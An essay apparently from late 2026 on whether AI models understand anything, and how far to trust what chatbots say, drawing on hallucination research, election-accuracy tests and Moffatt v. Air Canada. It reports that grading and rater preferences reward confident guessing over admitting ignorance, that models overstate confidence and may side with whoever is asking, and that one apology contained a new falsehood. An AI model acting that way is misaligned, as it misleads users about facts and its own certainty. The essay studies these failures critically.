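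We can also ask the system about the picture. A machine that had only matched white shapes couldn't say where Plato is standing. In October 2026 OpenAI released 372 AI-generated results, including a proof of the unique games conjecture, on which Moshkovitz had worked for much of her career. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The Mathocalypse* that she found the paper so badly written that she couldn't read it without AI help. When she asked Astra what one component of the proof was supposed to achieve, it combined claims from all over the paper into a reasonable statement. Floridi could reply that her question and Astra's answer were more white pieces. He could say the same about any question and answer, so the analogy can't help us find out whether a system understands.

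### What would understanding explain?

Suppose two pupils both give a correct proof, and their teacher then changes the problem slightly. The pupil who had memorised the proof gets stuck, while the other adapts it. We explain the second pupil's success by saying that she understood the proof. But if a machine can do original mathematics without understanding, it seems we didn't need understanding to explain her success either.

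Floridi doesn't have to accept this, because the same result can have different causes. Understanding may explain the pupil's success while something else explains the machine's. Helicopters fly without flapping wings, but that doesn't show that flapping does nothing for birds.

But machines differ in the same way as the pupils. The small network that learned clock arithmetic first memorised its examples, then learned a method that worked for new sums. Floridi would describe both stages as syntax without understanding. Yet the change explains the network's success on new sums, just as understanding explains the second pupil's. If he won't call this a small amount of understanding, he needs another word for it, and it is then unclear what "understanding" adds to an explanation of success.

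Floridi has three ways to respond. One is to say that mathematics suits machines unusually well. He uses the term "enveloping" for adapting an environment to what a machine can do. As Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction* explains, a dishwasher succeeds because it works inside a closed box built for it. Mathematics provides a similarly suitable environment, with exact definitions, a huge written record and now programs that check proofs. This helps to explain why AI reached the top in mathematics before it could reliably tidy a kitchen. It does not explain how the model found the ideas, because human mathematicians worked in the same environment and had been stuck for decades.

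Another response is that people still have to do the understanding. Huiberts believed the disproof because of its Lean certificate, before looking at the proof, so she knew the conjecture was false without knowing why. The same month, an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous statement about prime numbers, came with 17.4 million lines of Lean code. Aaronson (2026), in the ironically titled *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, predicted that mathematicians will be satisfied only when they can explain and reconstruct the ideas themselves, which may take years. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, go further. They define a proof as something that people can share and that gives them understanding, and they think the AI proofs have not done this. William Thurston made a similar point earlier. Bessis (2026), in *The fall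 of the theorem economy*, quotes him as saying that mathematics produces "clarity and understanding" and not theorems by themselves.

This is a good account of what mathematicians want, and unreadable proofs give Montemayor some support, since a writer who considered what readers already knew would not have cited irrelevant work. But the account concerns whether *readers* understand. People also write proofs that nobody else can follow, and we don't conclude that the writers lacked understanding. In the spanning-tree case, readers understood the model's output well enough to simplify it.

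The remaining response, which Floridi gives in the Public Seminar conversation, is to use "understanding" for something other than success at solving problems. He grants that animals have a simple kind of semantics. Bees, for example, dance to tell each other where food is. But he considers using language to interpret the world and our place in it uniquely human, as far as we know. This kind of understanding may explain why anyone cares about prime numbers, and Astra quite plausibly lacks it. However, defining understanding this way makes his conclusion much weaker, because a system could lack this human way of making sense of life and still understand spanning trees in the ordinary sense in which a good student does.

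### Could any result count against decoupling?

The introduction to Instituto Humanitas Unisinos' interview *A teoria do apocalipse da IA é a soma de desinformação* (3 December 2026) reports that Floridi finds the change AI brings "surprising" but still insists that nobody should call it intelligence.

Machines can solve some problems without understanding anything, as a calculator shows, and no later success can refute this. A stronger claim is that no problem requires understanding. This would be doubtful if machines kept failing for decades at some kind of task that people can do. Original mathematics used to be a good candidate for such a task, so the November results are some evidence for the stronger claim, provided that the models really don't understand.

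Whether language models actually solve problems without understanding anything is a separate question that needs testing, and Floridi treats the evidence unevenly. When ChatGPT wrongly answered the question about Laura, he said this illustrated that it understood nothing. If a later model answers correctly, or finds a better algorithm, he could say this illustrates how much a system can do without understanding. To make his claim testable, he would have to say beforehand what a system that did understand would do differently.

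Floridi's own writings contain two suggestions. In 2023 he wrote that someone really knows a topic when she can correct and improve an encyclopedia entry about it, and decide whether the entry should exist. Astra improved on what experts had written about spanning trees. It didn't decide that the problem was worth solving, but neither does a student whose supervisor picks the topic. In the 2025 conversation, Floridi says that human meaning requires a special detachment from the world, so that we aren't always stuck in the here and now. A model that reasons about shapes in more dimensions than anyone could write out isn't obviously confined to its surroundings, though Floridi would probably deny that it is making sense of anything.

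Researchers could also look inside such a model. They might find that it represents the overall plan of a proof before it works out the details. They could then check whether changing the plan changes the later steps to match, as editing the internal board changed Othello-GPT's moves. A functionalist would count such a plan as evidence of understanding, and its absence as evidence against. People who tie understanding to consciousness or life could ignore either result, because they require something else. Floridi could call the plan more syntax. If he would say this whatever the researchers found, his claim that AI understands nothing follows from how he uses the word "understand", and the proofs of November 2026 are not evidence for or against it.

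## Should a lack of understanding change how far we trust what models say?

Floridi and Chiriatti thought GPT-3's lack of understanding should limit our trust in what it says, and told its users to rely on their own common sense and moral compass instead. They expected people to use such systems anyway, and predicted that text would cost almost nothing to produce. A good deal of it would be "semantic garbage", from cheap novels to articles in predatory journals, which publish nearly anything for a fee. Clickbait and fake news would become easier to write and to tailor to each reader. Professional writers would replace cut and paste with "prompt & collate". Most readers wouldn't know whether a person or a machine had written a text, and probably wouldn't mind. Floridi and Chiriatti also thought we might need clear boundaries between human and artificial work, like the visible repairs on a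 restored vase, and new ways to decide who is responsible for a text.

Common sense protects readers well against an absurd claim, such as ten feet fitting in a shoe, but much less against a false claim that sounds right.

### Plausible but untrue

In 2022 Adam Sobieszek and Tadeusz Price argued in *Minds and Machines* that GPT-3's main weakness is truth, not meaning. They thought it handles many relations of meaning competently, because it can translate, write a program from a description, and work out that a hat is to a head as a shoe is to a foot. In their view, the question about feet and shoes tests whether a system tells the truth about actual shoes. They called this the "Truing Test" and described three limits they expected to hold for any model trained only to predict text.

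The regularity limit is that a model can learn to answer a question only if the right answers follow some pattern in text. The priming limit is that the prompt must also call up the right pattern, and sometimes no prompt can. For example, no wording could get a model trained in 2020 to recall the results of the 2022 Winter Olympics. The modal limit is that a model can't reliably stick to what is true rather than what could have been true.

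Sobieszek and Price gave three reasons for the modal limit. First, many facts can't be compressed. You can't work out where the British politician John Prescott was born from other facts about him, so a model can only memorise it. Second, the training text mixes news reports with novels, mistakes and lies, without labels to distinguish them. Third, adding "answer truthfully" to the prompt doesn't help, because characters in detective novels also promise to tell the truth, and they mean what is true in the story.

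Prescott was born in Prestatyn, Wales, in 1938. GPT-3 wrote that he was born in Hull and gave a year that was wrong but close. He had studied in Hull and represented it in Parliament, so he is strongly associated with the town.

Readers easily miss an error that closely resembles the truth. In 1981 the psychologists Erickson and Mattson asked people how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark. More than half answered "two", although most of them knew that the Ark was Noah's. Moses and Noah are similar enough that people don't notice the wrong name, an effect called the Moses illusion. Sobieszek and Price pointed out that GPT-3 tends to make this sort of substitution.

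People also judge a claim by who makes it, and they tend to believe a text less if they know an AI wrote it. But a journalist who drafts an article with a model publishes it under her own name, so readers may not know a model was involved. Sobieszek and Price therefore predicted that plausible errors would build up in public texts, that later models would train on those texts, and that each generation of models would have more trouble with the truth than the last. They called this the modal drift hypothesis.

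Their second reason is overstated, because text contains clues to its reliability. Encyclopedias are written differently from novels, and independent true reports of an event tend to agree more than false ones do. A network that predicts text well could learn from both clues. Their point about facts that don't compress is stronger, and later research made it precise.

### Why models guess

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn.

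They show that a base model will produce such errors even if every sentence in its training text is true. Their proof uses the model to sort statements into valid ones and errors, by counting a statement as valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability. The test is half true statements and half random errors. Leaving out some small corrections, they prove that

error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting

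If the training text never mentions someone's birthday, the model can only guess whether a claim about it is true. It will therefore misjudge about half of such claims, and if it names a date itself, it will nearly always be wrong.

Kalai and colleagues estimate how many facts are missing in this way using a method that goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose a birdwatcher has recorded 100 birds, and 20 of them are each the only one of their species on the list. The chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is then about 20 per cent. Similarly, if 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, a base model should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. Models seldom make mistakes about Einstein's birthday, because many texts mention it.

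None of this applies to a model that answers "I don't know" whenever it is unsure. OpenAI's research summary, *Why language models hallucinate*, concludes that hallucinations are not inevitable because models can answer this way. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a proof by Xu and others that no language model can be free of hallucination on all inputs. This seems to contradict OpenAI's conclusion, but the proof counts every mismatch between the model's output and the correct answer as a hallucination, which usually includes "I don't know".

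Post-training could teach models to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the tests that developers use discourage it. Of the ten influential benchmarks they examined, nine mark each answer as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". A model that guesses whenever it is unsure will therefore score higher than an otherwise identical model that admits its uncertainty. Human ratings can have a similar effect. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that raters often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one, so a model can earn more reward for making up a plausible answer than for admitting it doesn't know.

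Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence target, *t*, in the instructions for each question. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If the model has a probability *p* of being right, its expected score for answering is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

This is positive exactly when *p* is greater than *t*, so the model does best by answering only when its confidence is above the target.

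| Chance of being right | *t* = 0 (ordinary marking) | *t* = 0.5 | *t* = 0.75 | *t* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | −0.40 | −1.80 | −6.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Under ordinary marking, even a model with a 30 per cent chance of being right should guess. With a target of 0.75, a model should guess only in the last row. *Nature* published a later version of the paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026).

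These results support Sobieszek and Price on isolated facts like Prescott's birthplace, but later systems have two ways around their limits. Post-training can reward a model for accuracy, which gives it information about truth that the original text did not. Kalai and colleagues report that post-training has reduced how often models repeat conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. In retrieval, a program searches for relevant documents and adds them to the prompt, so the model can answer questions about events after its training and doesn't have to rely on its training for Prescott's birthplace. But if the search finds nothing clear, ordinary marking still rewards a guess.

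### How often chatbots are wrong

The 2026 American elections led to several tests of chatbots. Voting rules differ between states and often change, so questions about them are harder than most, and the results don't measure how often chatbots are wrong in general.

For *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) asked six chatbots questions about ten states in June, with web search switched on. They found that 12 per cent of the English answers to ordinary voters' questions were outdated or inaccurate. About another 16 per cent had the basic facts right but left out something a voter might need. Meta's Muse Spark twice gave the wrong date for Election Day. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did best, with 89 per cent of its answers accurate and complete, compared with 61 per cent for Muse Spark. Every model did worse in Spanish.

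States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) tested ChatGPT and Google's AI answers in autumn 2025 and again early in 2026. The share of answers with a factual error fell from 8.2 per cent to zero for ChatGPT and from 6.9 per cent to zero for Google. During the second round, however, Google began to replace many of its written answers with lists of links. A list of links can't misstate a deadline, much as a refusal to answer meets Floridi's soundness condition. ChatGPT kept writing answers, but when asked who was running for governor, it gave an incomplete list 89 per cent of the time.

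In May, Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reported a much higher error rate from a study by the company Forum AI, which asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news. The latest test, published at the end of October, is Schaul and Duncan's *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (2026). *The Washington Post* had six chatbots write more than 3,000 voter guides for addresses in every county in the United States. Forty-eight per cent of the time, the chatbots failed to say which congressional district an address was in. ChatGPT listed a Senate race in Missouri that did not exist, and Anthropic's Claude listed local politicians in Wyoming as candidates for federal office. OpenAI and Anthropic had promoted partnerships that supply their chatbots with trusted election information, but these did not prevent significant errors.

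| Test | What counted as a failure | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| States United, autumn 2025 | a factual error | 6.9% (Google), 8.2% (ChatGPT) |
| States United, early 2026 | a factual error | 0% |
| Forum AI, reported in May 2026 | at least one factual error in an answer about elections | nearly 36% |
| De la Fuente and colleagues, June 2026, English | outdated or inaccurate | 12% |
| De la Fuente and colleagues, June 2026, Spanish | outdated or inaccurate | 18% |
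| Schaul and Duncan, October 2026 | no congressional district given for an address | 48% |

The tests used different questions and marking methods, so the table doesn't show whether chatbots got better or worse during the year. De la Fuente and colleagues also chose states that had recently changed their rules, and asked each question only once. But the figures show that mistakes about practical matters were still common in autumn 2026, when models had already reached 94 per cent on the difficult mathematics of FrontierMath. Skill at mathematics doesn't guarantee accuracy on practical matters, because a model can't work out this year's registration deadline in Ohio by reasoning alone.

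Some evidence supports the forecast that errors would build up in public texts. Many of the errors Schaul and Duncan describe came from websites that contained false information and seemed to have been written with help from AI.

This is the kind of loop that Sobieszek and Price feared, although here the errors came back through web search rather than training. Search makes the loop faster, because a false page can affect answers as soon as a chatbot finds it. It also makes the loop easier to break, because correcting or removing the page is enough, without retraining the model. So far there is little sign of the decline Sobieszek and Price predicted, in which each generation of models is less truthful than the last.

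Whether to trust a chatbot also depends on the alternative. In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), an experiment with the company NewsGuard, chatbots were less likely than traditional search engines to expose users to false stories spread by foreign states. The AI summaries above search results did worse than the search engines.

### Does trust require understanding?

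Floridi and Chiriatti advise people to do their sums with a phone app, which understands nothing. We trust the app because it gets sums right, and we trust a thermometer because its readings have matched those of other thermometers. So a lack of understanding can't be enough reason to distrust something.

Understanding isn't enough for trust either. The people who answered "two" to the question about Moses understood the question, and most knew the story, but they still got it wrong. Doctors and lawyers also make mistakes about things they understand well, which is one reason hospitals use checklists.

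If we judge a chatbot by its track record, we can ignore the philosophy, but its record on one kind of question is a weaker guide to another kind than a thermometer's record is to its next reading. GPT-5.5 gave accurate and complete answers to 89 per cent of voters' questions in English but 82 per cent in Spanish, and its accuracy on birthdays or proofs would be different again. Even a small error rate matters more when someone needs several answers. If a voter needs five correct answers, and each independently has an 89 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all five are right is only 56 per cent.

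Understanding could make a speaker more trustworthy in three ways that a track record doesn't capture. First, it helps in unfamiliar cases. Suppose one nurse gives the dose printed in a table, while another knows that the dose depends on how well a patient's kidneys work. They will give the same doses until they see a patient the table doesn't cover. The second nurse's understanding is a reason to trust her with that patient, even though she has never treated one like him.

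In a similar case from the election tests, DeepSeek's V4 Pro based 20 per cent of its English answers on past elections. An election clerk who understood why deadlines change would have checked the new ones. But we can test a model on unfamiliar cases without settling whether it understands, for example by changing the rules in a question and seeing whether the answer changes to match. Evidence about how a model works also helps. Researchers found that the small network that adds numbers on a clock uses a general method, so they have a reason to expect right answers to new sums, whether or not we call the method understanding.

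Someone who understands a topic can also often tell when she has made a mistake or when a question is beyond her. Models have some of this ability. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* cites research by Kadavath and others in which larger models estimated fairly accurately how likely they were to be right on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, by contrast, describes models as systematically overestimating how likely they are to be right. Both can be true, because the first result covers only certain kinds of question, and a model may have information about its own uncertainty that its training doesn't reward it for using.

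Working through a problem step by step can also reveal an error. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many times the letter D occurs in "DEEPSEEK", it answered two or three in all ten attempts. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason before it answers, spelled out the word and counted one. The network receives text as tokens that don't show individual letters, so spelling out the word makes the letters available to count.

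We also learn how sure people are from how they word their answers. "John must be at home" usually means that the speaker hasn't seen him there but has worked it out from evidence, such as his lights being on. In *The Human and the Mechanical*, Giannakidou and Mari (2024) argue that such wording reflects a judgement about truth, which people base partly on evidence about the world and partly on their own beliefs and preferences. They think ChatGPT has neither and can only mimic the judgement.

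Even if a model only mimics the use of words like "must", those words could be useful. If its answers containing "probably" turn out to be right 70 per cent of the time, and those containing "certainly" 99 per cent of the time, readers can rely on the difference. Testers can measure whether a model's wording is informative in this way. If answers with "certainly" are right no more often than answers with "probably", readers should ignore both words.

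The remaining advantage is that a person can answer for what she says. She can give her reasons, withdraw the claim, apologise and accept blame. A chatbot can produce the words for all of this, but when ChatGPT apologised to Amanda Guinzburg, its apology contained a new falsehood about what it had read. A person can also lose her job or her friends for misleading someone, while a chatbot does not.

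### The charge of bullshit

Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024), in *ChatGPT is bullshit*, argue that the problem is a lack of concern for truth. They take the term "bullshit" from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who held that a liar pays attention to the truth because he wants to hide it, whereas a bullshitter doesn't care whether what he says is true. A salesman who says whatever will close the deal is a bullshitter, even if much of it happens to be true.

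Hicks, Humphries and Slater distinguish two kinds of bullshit. Hard bullshit requires an intention to mislead the audience about the speaker's aims, while soft bullshit requires only a lack of concern for the truth. They say that ChatGPT produces at least soft bullshit, because its purpose is to write text that looks human. Whether it also produces hard bullshit depends on whether it has intentions. They prefer "bullshit" to "hallucination" because the latter wrongly suggests that the system normally perceives the world and sometimes misperceives it. On their view, ChatGPT's true answers are bullshit as well as its false ones, because the same process produces both.

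This charge fits a base model well, and it is close to what Sobieszek and Price said about GPT-3. One reply is that it fits later systems less well. If training rewards correct answers and penalises confident mistakes, the truth affects what the model learns to write. A model that searches for a deadline and changes its answer when the official page has changed is also responding to the facts, unlike Frankfurt's salesman. Hicks, Humphries and Slater could answer that the reward often depends on what raters like. That is a fair objection to some kinds of training, but it means that how far the charge applies depends on how a company has trained its model.

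Another reply is that indifference to truth is a fault only in someone who could have cared. Giannakidou and Mari argue that a system without a concept of truth can't lie, and one could add that it can't be indifferent to the truth either. Dale similarly said that GPT-3 is incapable of mistakes. Soft bullshit avoids this objection because it requires only a lack of concern for truth. But then the word implies much less blame than when we apply it to a salesman. The blame would fall on people who know how often a model is wrong and still present it as a reliable source.

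We can't infer from the label how often a system is right. A chatbot with no concern for truth could still answer 99 per cent of questions correctly, because its developers cared about truth when they trained it. Stone and Stojnić warn that true statements wouldn't be enough. They don't think a chatbot would be better if it said the kind of thing ChatGPT told Guinzburg and made it true. In their view, designers need a much broader understanding of how their systems affect people.

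### Who answers for a chatbot

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and he asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him that he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. He flew from Vancouver to Toronto and back, then applied, but the airline refused because its policy did not allow applications after travel. The chatbot's answer had included a link to a page on the same website that explained this policy.

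Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot had told him. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He ruled that Air Canada was responsible for all the information on its website, whether it came from a page or a chatbot, and had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate. He said customers should not have to check one part of the website against another. Moffatt received about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

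The tribunal did not have to decide whether the chatbot understood the policy. The airline gave it no information about how the chatbot worked, so we don't know whether it was a language model. The tribunal applied the existing law on negligent misrepresentation, which also covers a careless statement on a web page, although Floridi and Chiriatti had expected that we would need new mechanisms for allocating responsibility.

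The ruling doesn't bind other courts, and the case was easy in some respects. One company ran the chatbot and set the policy, and the customer lost a definite sum of money. If a general-purpose assistant repeats a false voting deadline from someone else's website and a user passes it on to a friend, the developer, the website's owner and the user may all share the blame, but none of them can restore the friend's vote if she misses the real deadline.

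### What a user can check

A user deciding how far to trust a model's answer can first consider what kind of fact is in question. A model is more likely to be right about something that thousands of texts mention than about an obscure person's birthday or a rule that changed last month. This difference comes from how models learn, and it holds whether or not they understand what they learn.

Asking the same question several times, in new conversations, can expose a guess. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for the same person, which couldn't all be right. Agreement is weaker evidence, because a model can make the same mistake every time. DeepSeek-V3, for example, never counted just one D in "DEEPSEEK". Asking a chatbot whether it is sure is also a poor check, since training may have rewarded it for sounding sure or for agreeing with the user.

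It is better to open the source a chatbot cites and check whether it supports the claim. States United mentions a study for *The New York Times* in which the cited sources did not support between 37 and 56 per cent of the answers from Google's AI summaries, depending on the model. Even an answer with many references needs checking, since De la Fuente and colleagues found no clear link between a model's citation habits and its accuracy. According to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026), the most professional-looking answers in the Forum AI study were the most likely to contain hidden factual errors.

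Who runs the source also matters. States United recommends states' official election websites because the office that publishes a deadline also administers it. ChatGPT mentioned such a site in 88 per cent of its answers about where to vote, a question it can't answer without the voter's address, but in only 34 per cent of its answers to other questions. So users often have to find the official site themselves.

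Users can check some answers by acting on them. Stone and Stojnić quote the journalist Ezra Klein, who needed a camp for his children on two odd days and asked GPT-5. It found almost a dozen, all real, and he enrolled his children in one. A wrong suggestion would have wasted only a phone call. But users have to check a drug dose or a voting deadline before acting on it.

Moral advice is harder to check, because no official website lists the right answers. A user can still check the facts that the advice relies on. They can also describe the same dispute from the other person's side, and if the chatbot now takes that side, it is probably agreeing with whoever is asking. Floridi and Chiriatti's advice to rely on one's own moral compass is still good, but a chatbot that repeats the user's opinion in better prose can easily seem to confirm that opinion.
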